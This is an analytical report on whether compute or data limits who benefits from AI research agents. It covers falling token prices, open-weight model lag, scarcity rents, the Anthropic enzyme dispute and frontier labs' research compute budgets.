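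The two results conflict because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, since models grew so quickly. The laboratories shifted their spending towards compute as its price fell, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But if the relevant input is experiments, they spent a growing share of their money on it even as its relative price rose, which suggests they could not do without it.

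Neither number deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this in effect assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. A different way of calculating compute prices also lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

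Later work has not produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. Their elasticities would be the same under any constant ratio, and the two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about these budgets.

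Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign extra staff or compute to teams and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

For a university group, *x* may matter more than the elasticity. If small runs predict large ones, the group can test an idea about frontier models for a thousandth of the price. If they don't, the cost of taking part rises every time the leading companies build a larger model. Chan and colleagues consider it unresolved whether small runs are predictive enough. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

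### Research that makes its own data

In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, have software check the attempt, and learn from the result. Chan and colleagues say this is how developers have got around the shortage of human-written examples. Anyone with more compute can therefore generate more training data. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest in such fields, perhaps solving long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier subjects stays slow.

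Such checks are rare in biology. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug. Scientists have spent a decade trying to predict which patients will respond to it, and small differences in study design have led to entirely different conclusions. An agent could run thousands of such analyses overnight without learning which was right.

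Even where software checks the results, a shortage of people may limit research before a shortage of chips does. Somebody still has to choose a question worth answering and work out what a 17-million-line proof means. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had money left when the experts rejected their papers. The scarce input for these jobs was judgement, and it is not obvious that more compute or more data would have supplied it.

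### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the discovery of a novel enzyme system. The discovery is a useful test of the argument because two groups disagree about whether private data contributed to it. Anthropic had formed a biology research group that spring and built a laboratory for it. The group reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude agents had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

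The scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had them search databases of billions of gene sequences for similar enzymes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to the enzyme's gene in some viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

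The search was cheap. It used 210 million tokens, according to 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites The Verge. Even at $50 per million, the output price that Willison's estimate implied for GPT-6 Astra, it would have cost $10,500. The actual cost was probably lower, since agents mostly read, and developers usually charge less for input than for output. OpenAI's agents wrote over 600 times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem.

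Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that the group had not published its findings but had used Claude for years to write code and draft text. Mestre had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He said that his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment a year before the other team did, and had shared the result with Claude.

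Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later models, though he accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that the company acknowledged earlier studies of the enzyme itself and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and an additional protein. Mestre says his group had also found the repeats and the protein. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing what the agents did, and Anthropic has not described its exact prompts.

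If Anthropic is right, a newcomer with a good model and existing databases needed less than a day to find a lead that specialists had spent years on, which would support the premise that public data is enough. Mestre suspects instead that unpublished knowledge, which the company obtained from a customer, helped produce the result.

The price of compute does not explain in either case why Copenhagen did not announce first. Many research groups could find $10,000, and this one had used Claude for years and had a long head start, but it had not published before Anthropic did. Laboratory work now limits everyone, because the system's function is still unknown and human scientists have to do the experiments. Legal rights may also affect who profits. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre once advised, filed a patent in 2023 that covers the enzymes he found.

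Mestre is moving his projects away from Claude. Other researchers may do the same if they suspect that an AI company learns from their unpublished work, whether or not it does.

### Data that comes from users

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe a feedback loop that would make data a lasting advantage. As Sharp and colleagues summarise it, a dominant company uses its proprietary data to build more capable agents. These agents improve its services and attract more users, who generate more data. Smaller rivals may be unable to catch up.

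This is a serious objection to the premise that anyone can copy data. A developer's usage data grows with its market share, and the developer has good reason to keep that data private. Research sessions could be especially valuable because they record the failed approaches that published papers leave out. The enzyme dispute and Buckmaster's questions to OpenAI are both about whether such material reached a competitor. How strong the loop is therefore depends partly on what a developer's terms allow it to learn from its customers.

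The loop mainly affects which company builds the best agent. It doesn't change the differences in compute among customers who use the same agent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a second loop, in which compute enables better models, better models attract customers, and their payments finance more compute. The two loops are hard to separate because a company that gets ahead through data can spend the proceeds on chips. Data may therefore explain the company's initial lead even where compute explains why others can't catch up.

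### Which input binds in which field

Whether compute or data is the bigger limit on who benefits varies so much between fields that a single answer would be misleading. The last column below is a judgement based on the evidence, because nobody has measured these limits on a common scale.

| Field | Main sources of data | How someone checks a result | What binds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Published papers and the agents' own attempts | Software, for formal proofs | Compute, given a strong enough model |
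| Machine learning | The experiments themselves | Training runs lasting minutes to months | Experiment compute |
| Drug discovery | Public databases, company records, laboratory tests | Laboratory tests, then trials in people | Laboratory and clinical work |
| Social science | Surveys and records of people and firms | Often no decisive test | Access to data |

The argument that compute limits who benefits more than data does fits pure mathematics best. The data is public, and software can check a formal proof. A mathematician with the same model as a rich competitor is at a disadvantage mainly because the competitor can afford to try more problems and fail more often.

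Data is seldom the obstacle in machine learning, because experiments produce it. Researchers must pay for those experiments on top of a growing bill for agents. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run agents, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A university cannot match OpenAI's use of agents or its large experiments, but its position is much better if small runs turn out to predict large ones.

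Compute is the first obstacle in drug discovery, but not the only one. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of its designs worked, though the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. Anthropic considers 10 to 15% typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

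Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, or about 2,500 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this is more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. Claude had already made more than 30 of the open-source models used in such work about four times faster on average. If the whole job sped up by that much, it would cost about $2,500 per target.

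The laboratory work did not speed up in the same way. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which The Next Web notes still takes weeks whatever software is used. Most of the targets were standard ones that other scientists had studied extensively, and a team working on an unfamiliar target would have less public data to start from. A protein that binds to its target must also be shown to be safe and effective in people before it can become a drug. Companies that already own laboratories, trial results and the means to run new trials would keep those advantages even if compute were free.

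Social science fits the argument worst, and research on the economics of AI is itself an example. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research is close to accelerating under its own power. By their rough calculation, that acceleration would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make research at least 15% more productive. They compare this with a figure of 9%, which comes from a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported for their own work, spread over the 16 index points that models had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

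A better answer requires knowing how AI companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running agents. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of the budget shows how much a little more of that input would add. The list of existing evidence has "No data available" for the share that goes to running agents. An employee with access to the accounts could look up this figure, but an outside economist who used ten thousand agents to refine the model would still not know it.

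## Do falling prices and open models remove the barrier?

The price of a given AI capability falls so quickly that compute costs may shut small research groups out only for a few years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes job used tokens worth about $6.5 million at list price. Somebody with $6,500 could pay for the same job after a thousandfold fall in prices. If prices fall by a factor of *f* every year, the wait is

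years = log 1,000 ÷ log *f*

Published estimates of *f* range from less than 2 to 900, so the wait could last from about one year to more than a decade.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks, the price per token of matching an earlier model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for example, fell by a factor of 40 per year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would continue.

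A low price per token saves nothing if the model needs far more tokens. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI therefore estimated the cost of whole tasks, using five benchmarks of mathematics, science and game skills. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. They found that the cost had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 81% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question.

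The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. The decline averages 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to annual falls by a factor of 75 and just under 5. Emberson and Roodman suggest that scarcity keeps the price of a new capability high until competition and better engineering bring it down, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains, but they did not test this idea.

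If competition explains part of the fall in prices, that part of the saving is a one-off. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the technical part. In their data, the price of a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models and removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

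Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a given level of capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu estimated how the posted price per token rises with capability across 496 models, and how that relationship shifted from month to month. Other defensible treatments of the same data give 29% to 59% a year. Average posted prices rose slightly over the period, and buyers gained only because new models could do more for about the same money as the models they surpassed. Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index also covers the many models that such a buyer would never choose.

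| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Wait until $6.5 million becomes $6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Zhu's index | 13.5 years |
| 3 times | Better algorithms alone, from Gundlach and colleagues | 6.3 years |
| 5 times | Low end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | High end of the same range | 3 years |
| 13 times | Emberson and Roodman | 2.7 years |
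| 50 times | Within Epoch's earlier range for tokens | 1.8 years |

Emberson and Roodman's figure barely changes if we allow for the slowdown they found. If the quarterly fall eases steadily from 66% to 32% over two years and then stays there, the wait is still about 2.7 years. Zhu warns against forecasting from such a short and uneven period, so the 13.5 years is only an illustration.

It is unclear which rate applies to a long research job. Epoch's benchmarks consist of separate questions and puzzles, while the Navier–Stokes agents worked on one problem for days. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data were consistent with either a rise or a fall, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. They also covered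 only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so the result does not contradict the 13-fold figure.

Compute for experiments is getting cheaper more slowly than tokens are. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* reports that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, the price of computation takes about 20 years to fall a thousandfold. Better training methods can reduce the computation an experiment needs, but not if the research question requires a certain number of runs at a certain size. The Dublin agent's 2,400 GPU-hours would therefore remain a real expense long after its tokens had become almost free.

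### Old capabilities get cheaper, new ones get dearer

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. A group with a fixed budget can therefore do more each year and still fall further behind what the best models can do at full strength.

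Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more optimistic about rising bills and argues on its blog that agents cost more because they complete longer tasks. On tasks of a length that current models complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen as models have improved. Epoch AI's reply to Ord also accepts that harder tasks often need more steps.

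The 3% figure matters most to an employer who would otherwise pay a person. A doctoral student who would otherwise do the work alone saves no wages by using an agent and must find the money for it. Comparing an agent's cost with wages shows whether automation saves money, but whether a user can afford the agent depends on their budget.

In a working paper with Nicholas Brown, Heim and Pilz explain how efficiency can help small users without closing the gap with larger ones. They distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys better performance over time. Someone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better classifier than the $5 one.

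The same happens with research jobs. By the time the Navier–Stokes job costs $6,500, an organisation with $6.5 million can run a thousand such jobs, or one a thousand times larger. More people can then afford what that job could do, but the largest spenders still get new capabilities first.

The simple model assumes that everybody's budget stays constant and that everybody benefits equally from efficiency gains. In practice, the largest developers have increased their budgets much faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret, which widens the gap. However, the performance effect fades when there is a ceiling on useful performance. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget would improve performance very little.

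### The "meek models" argument

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that AI as a whole is approaching a similar ceiling. Because returns to compute diminish, they expect "meek" models, those with small compute budgets, to approach the performance of the best models even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a short research brief, describes the comparison behind the argument. Two developers start with $1,000 each for training a model. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year and the other never spends more than $1,000. Both train on the same kind of data. Both also benefit from the same progress, with computing power doubling about every two years and better algorithms doubling effective compute about every eight months. The measure of performance is loss, which is high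 when a model gives a low probability to the correct next piece of text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, so the gap between the developers is

gap in loss = *A* × (meek compute)^−α − *A* × (leader's compute)^−α

where *A* and α are constants. As both amounts of compute grow, both terms shrink towards zero, and so does the gap.

At the rates above, effective compute grows 4-fold a year for the meek developer and 14.4-fold for the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, estimates that halving the part of the loss that more compute can remove takes about 90 times the compute. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two developers in this part of the loss widens to about 24% of its starting value after three years, then narrows to 10% after ten years and just over 1% after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $366 million per model.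 So even if every assumption holds, the meek developer is well behind for most of a researcher's career.

The follow-up paper also shows that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. On a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the two models always converge in the long run because both approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute. Even a measure that rises by a fixed amount each time compute is squared grows too fast and leaves a permanent gap.

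A small difference in reliability between agents can matter a lot in long research jobs. Suppose an agent fails each step independently with a small probability ε, and any failure ruins the job. It then has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for an agent that fails 1% of steps and about 690 for one that fails 0.1%, although the two score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps. Real steps are not independent, since agents can notice and repair mistakes, but the difference can still grow large over a week's work.

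Whether falling prices remove the barrier depends on what the user wants to do. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the barrier has gone for someone who wants to beat people at chess, but someone who wants to beat other chess programs may still need more compute. A scientist who needs a routine analysis done correctly is like the person playing against people, while a mathematician trying to extend the longest argument an agent can sustain is closer to the one playing against programs.

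Several other conditions could invalidate the argument or delay convergence. The MIT brief leaves open whether the argument holds when models learn from synthetic data, or from data chosen as training proceeds, because they may then go beyond imitating people. New methods could also change how performance grows with compute. If leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, small developers catch up more slowly, and if no progress is shared, they stop catching up. But leading companies can keep multiplying their budgets only if revenue keeps pace, and once their spending stops growing exponentially, the gap in compute may shrink.

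### Four months behind

A small group may be able to download a good model instead of training one cheaply. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

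The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

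A four-month lag is short compared with most research projects, but it is measured against released models, so it understates how far outsiders are behind a laboratory's own researchers. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that nobody outside the company could use. An open-weight model that matched GPT-6 Astra four months after Astra's release would have been more than four months behind the model OpenAI used.

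Users of free weights also still have to pay to run them. Ord argues that this makes open weights less valuable as performance depends more on inference. In his example, training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers scale inference a hundredfold. Running costs then make up most of the total, so getting the weights for free, or even stealing them, saves relatively little. The scenario is extreme, because developers have released stronger models since he wrote in 2025. But if OpenAI had published the weights of its Navier–Stokes model, a university that wanted to repeat the job would still have needed chips to produce 130 billion tokens. It would have saved only whatever margin OpenAI charges above the cost of computation.

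Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few very good answers. They can use a lot of inference on each one, which lets a weaker open model reach the level they need. He raises this as a misuse risk, since someone trying to build a weapon may need help with only a few tasks.

### When being late matters

Being late does little harm when the result is public. Once a proof is published, any mathematician can build on it without running the job again, so few people will need the $6,500 version of the Navier–Stokes job. Waiting is also tolerable for an organisation with a problem nobody else can solve first, such as a hospital that wants to analyse its own records.

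A few days can decide who gets scientific credit, however. Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried out almost a year's work because OpenAI was about to publish. If OpenAI had been four months behind them, they could have finished their papers without rushing. Patents also reward speed, since a later inventor may need a licence to use an idea they reached independently.

A lead can bring rewards far out of proportion to its size. Heim and Pilz expect this where AI models compete directly, such as in trading or law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model, so the runner-up can get closer every year and still lose. A temporary lead may also become permanent if it lets the company operate at a scale that later entrants cannot match.

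In computer security, a lag in access to the best models can hurt or help defenders, depending on who gets them first. A defender who relies on open-weight models may be six or seven months behind an attacker with access to the best closed model, and the attacker can exploit a flaw in far less time. If defenders get the best models first, the same lag gives them time to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with cheaper models. Heim and Pilz call the interval before a new capability spreads a critical period, and they suggest that leading companies warn governments and provide defensive tools during it. After that period, many attackers can have the capability, even though the leading companies have more advanced models by then.

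### Who keeps the savings

Lower computing costs help researchers only if chip owners pass the savings on. When chips are scarce, owners can charge more than it costs to supply them, and the extra income is called a scarcity rent.

Suppose rival data centres can together run 1,000 research jobs a day at a cost of $10 each, and 5,000 people each want to run one. If the thousandth-highest bidder would pay $50, the price settles at about $50 and the owners make a profit of $40 per job. If a better method cuts the running cost to $1 but the data centres can still run only 1,000 jobs a day, the price stays at $50 and the profit rises to $49. If the method also lets the same chips run 10,000 jobs a day, all 5,000 people can run their jobs, and competition pushes the price towards $1.

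*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) derives this difference formally. In one version of the model, the number of chips and the demand for their output stay fixed while each chip becomes more productive, and the rent on compute falls towards zero. If compute and other inputs matter equally, doubling productivity cuts the rent by three quarters. In the other version, output has a hard cap that demand continues to exceed. The cost of production falls away, but the rent remains because users keep competing for the limited output. In Song's simulations, rent fell from 64 units to almost nothing in the first case and rose from 446 to 607 in the second.

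Even with a fixed stock of chips, rents can therefore fall if the work those chips can do grows faster than the work people want done. But demand for research is likely to rise as prices fall. If a job becomes ten times cheaper and researchers run twenty times as many, total spending doubles and the chips may be as scarce as before. This is the point of Song's title. He counts a good as abundant only when total spending on it shrinks towards nothing, however low its unit price.

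Song's results are theoretical, and the simulations use invented numbers. He used AI tools extensively for the derivations and says the proofs still need a final manual check. The model also assumes competitive pricing, so it leaves out companies that can keep prices high even when there is no shortage.

In 2026 the AI industry looked more like Song's capped case. *The Epoch Brief* reported an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic that spring. At least three times, the company's attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse, once for over a month. A shortage can therefore mean worse service or usage limits for users, even if the posted price stays the same.

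Zhu's price index fell steeply in 2025 but did not fall between January and July 2026. One would expect such a pause if demand had caught up with capacity, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a continued decline, and fewer cheap new models may have come out in those months. Any rents from scarce capacity would go to a few owners, since five large cloud companies held over two-thirds of the world's AI compute in April, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

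However, the cap is rising quickly. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic in August that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the expansion. The shortage was also uneven. While Anthropic was short of capacity, xAI could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it over to Anthropic.

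None of this evidence shows whether the shortage is of chips, memory or electricity, which affects how long rents last. If electricity is the limit, chips that do more work per watt raise the cap even without new power stations. If chips or memory are the limit, the cap rises only as fast as factories can produce more of them or developers learn to get more work out of each chip.

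## How much research compute do companies, universities and individuals have?

Frontier laboratories give their staff research budgets that few outsiders could match. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. OpenAI reported in an update that by October the median had reached $2,400 and the 90th percentile $23,000.

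### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The table converts these rates into yearly totals, assuming 250 working days, and compares them with more familiar budgets. The salary and grant are illustrative round numbers. The last column divides each total by $550, roughly what a failed attempt at an open Erdős problem cost at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

| Budget | Per year | Attempts it would buy |
|---|---|---|
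| A $200-a-month subscription | $2,400 | 4 |
| A postdoctoral researcher's salary | $70,000 | 130 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, August rate | $150,000 | 270 |
| A research grant | $250,000 | 450 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October rate | $600,000 | 1,100 |
| 90th percentile at OpenAI, August rate | $1.75 million | 3,200 |
| 90th percentile at OpenAI, October rate | $5.75 million | 10,500 |

At October's rate, the median researcher's agents use as much compute in a day, measured in dollars, as the subscription costs in a year. The yearly sums assume that this rate holds all year, but a researcher at the 90th percentile one month may not be there the next.

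OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, in agent-workdays of eight hours. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by October it used 5.7, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The October figure equals about 46 hours of agent time per person per day, or nearly two agents running around the clock. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. These counts include subagents that other agents launched.

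Anthropic has published a count of its agents instead of their cost. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is three times as many as OpenAI's successful group had on the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody outside Anthropic can convert the count into dollars without knowing how many tokens each agent used.

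Both companies sell agents and chose which figures to release. Neither compared its researchers with a similar group without agents. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Its "researchers" include everyone in its research organisation, even managers and people who build infrastructure, and its usage figures exclude some tools.

Much of this agent time also goes to tasks other than autonomous research. In OpenAI's August data, agents wrote code, answered technical questions and monitored training runs, while high-level planning made up very little of their output. By October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour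 research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

OpenAI's researchers evidently still value the agents. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This resembles the survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues proposed to learn how well one input replaces another. The answers suggest that a typical team would rather run fewer experiments than lose its agents, although the choice was hypothetical.

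### How a laboratory divides its compute

A frontier laboratory has to split its chips between customers, final training runs and research. Anthropic revealed part of its split in its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated the following figures from the prospectus.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
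|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Training, research and internal use grew from about half of the total to two-thirds. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends as much on them every ten minutes as Epoch AI spent on its whole effort to solve Erdős problems.

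According to the prospectus, serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, which suggests how far list prices exceed the cost of computation. If OpenAI's ratio is similar, the $600,000 of inference that its median researcher would use in a year at October's rate costs the company about $90,000, while an outsider would pay the full price. But Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so giving chips to its researchers also costs it revenue, and the real cost to Anthropic may be closer to the list price.

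Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how much of the $5.93 billion went to final training runs, which produce the models it releases. For three other companies, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share. They started from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that each released model took to train and converted it into dollars:

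cost = FLOP ÷ (operations per chip-hour at full speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. The calculation uses Nvidia's H800 chip, which performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

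Final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at all three companies.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published their total spending when they listed in Hong Kong. OpenAI's total comes from press reports. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages are shares of spending, not computation, and experiments get less computation per dollar because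 chips sit idle between runs.

If roughly 90% of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that already knows what works could build a similar model for much less. Companies behind the frontier should then spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would be one way to save on experiments.

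The way a company divides its chips between uses can change within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

### Early access to unreleased models

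Laboratory staff can use new models before anyone else. OpenAI's median daily use stayed around $150 in early July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had the model more than a month before its release.

OpenAI did not explain the jump, which could have other causes. The company released GPT-5.6 in July, and because everyone could use it, the release may have caused some of the jump. Switching models can also raise the dollar figure without any extra work. Astra's API price is about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a researcher who switched from Sol to Astra and used the same number of tokens would appear to have doubled their use.

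Mink argues in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that early access and large budgets reinforce each other. Early access gives staff time to work out how to use a powerful model, and large budgets let them apply what they learn at scale. He also notes that the size of this advantage is hard to measure.

The Navier–Stokes job is the clearest example of an advantage that outsiders could not buy, because none of them could have paid to use the model in the 11 days between the start of its training and the announcement. Those who rely on open-weight models have to wait even longer. Insiders also face restrictions. From 7 August, OpenAI's staff could run Astra only in research environments with stronger security.

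### Owners and tenants

The five largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that frontier laboratories did not yet use most of the world total. Despite its heavy spending, OpenAI owned hardly any compute in 2024, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. MiniMax rents all of its research and development compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai appears to rent most of the compute it uses for research and development.

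A laboratory that rents compute depends on its suppliers in several ways. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Part of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes back to the companies whose chips run it. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after marketing and partner fees.

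Marciniak points out in a review of concentration in AI that this structure can make a market look more varied than it is. A customer may choose among several models that all run on the same company's cloud. Changing provider is also expensive once a customer has adapted its data, security and staff training to one system. Anthropic limits the risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

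Companies that rent compute at this scale commit money years before they know what their models will earn. Anthropic redacted the total of its commitments from its public prospectus, and estimates differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two of them. Reuters, using an earlier, confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including potential spending as well as firm commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a third figure of up to $567 billion.

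Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the hardware, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in spring 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the prospectus, puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. That cash alone would cover the five deals for about 15 months.

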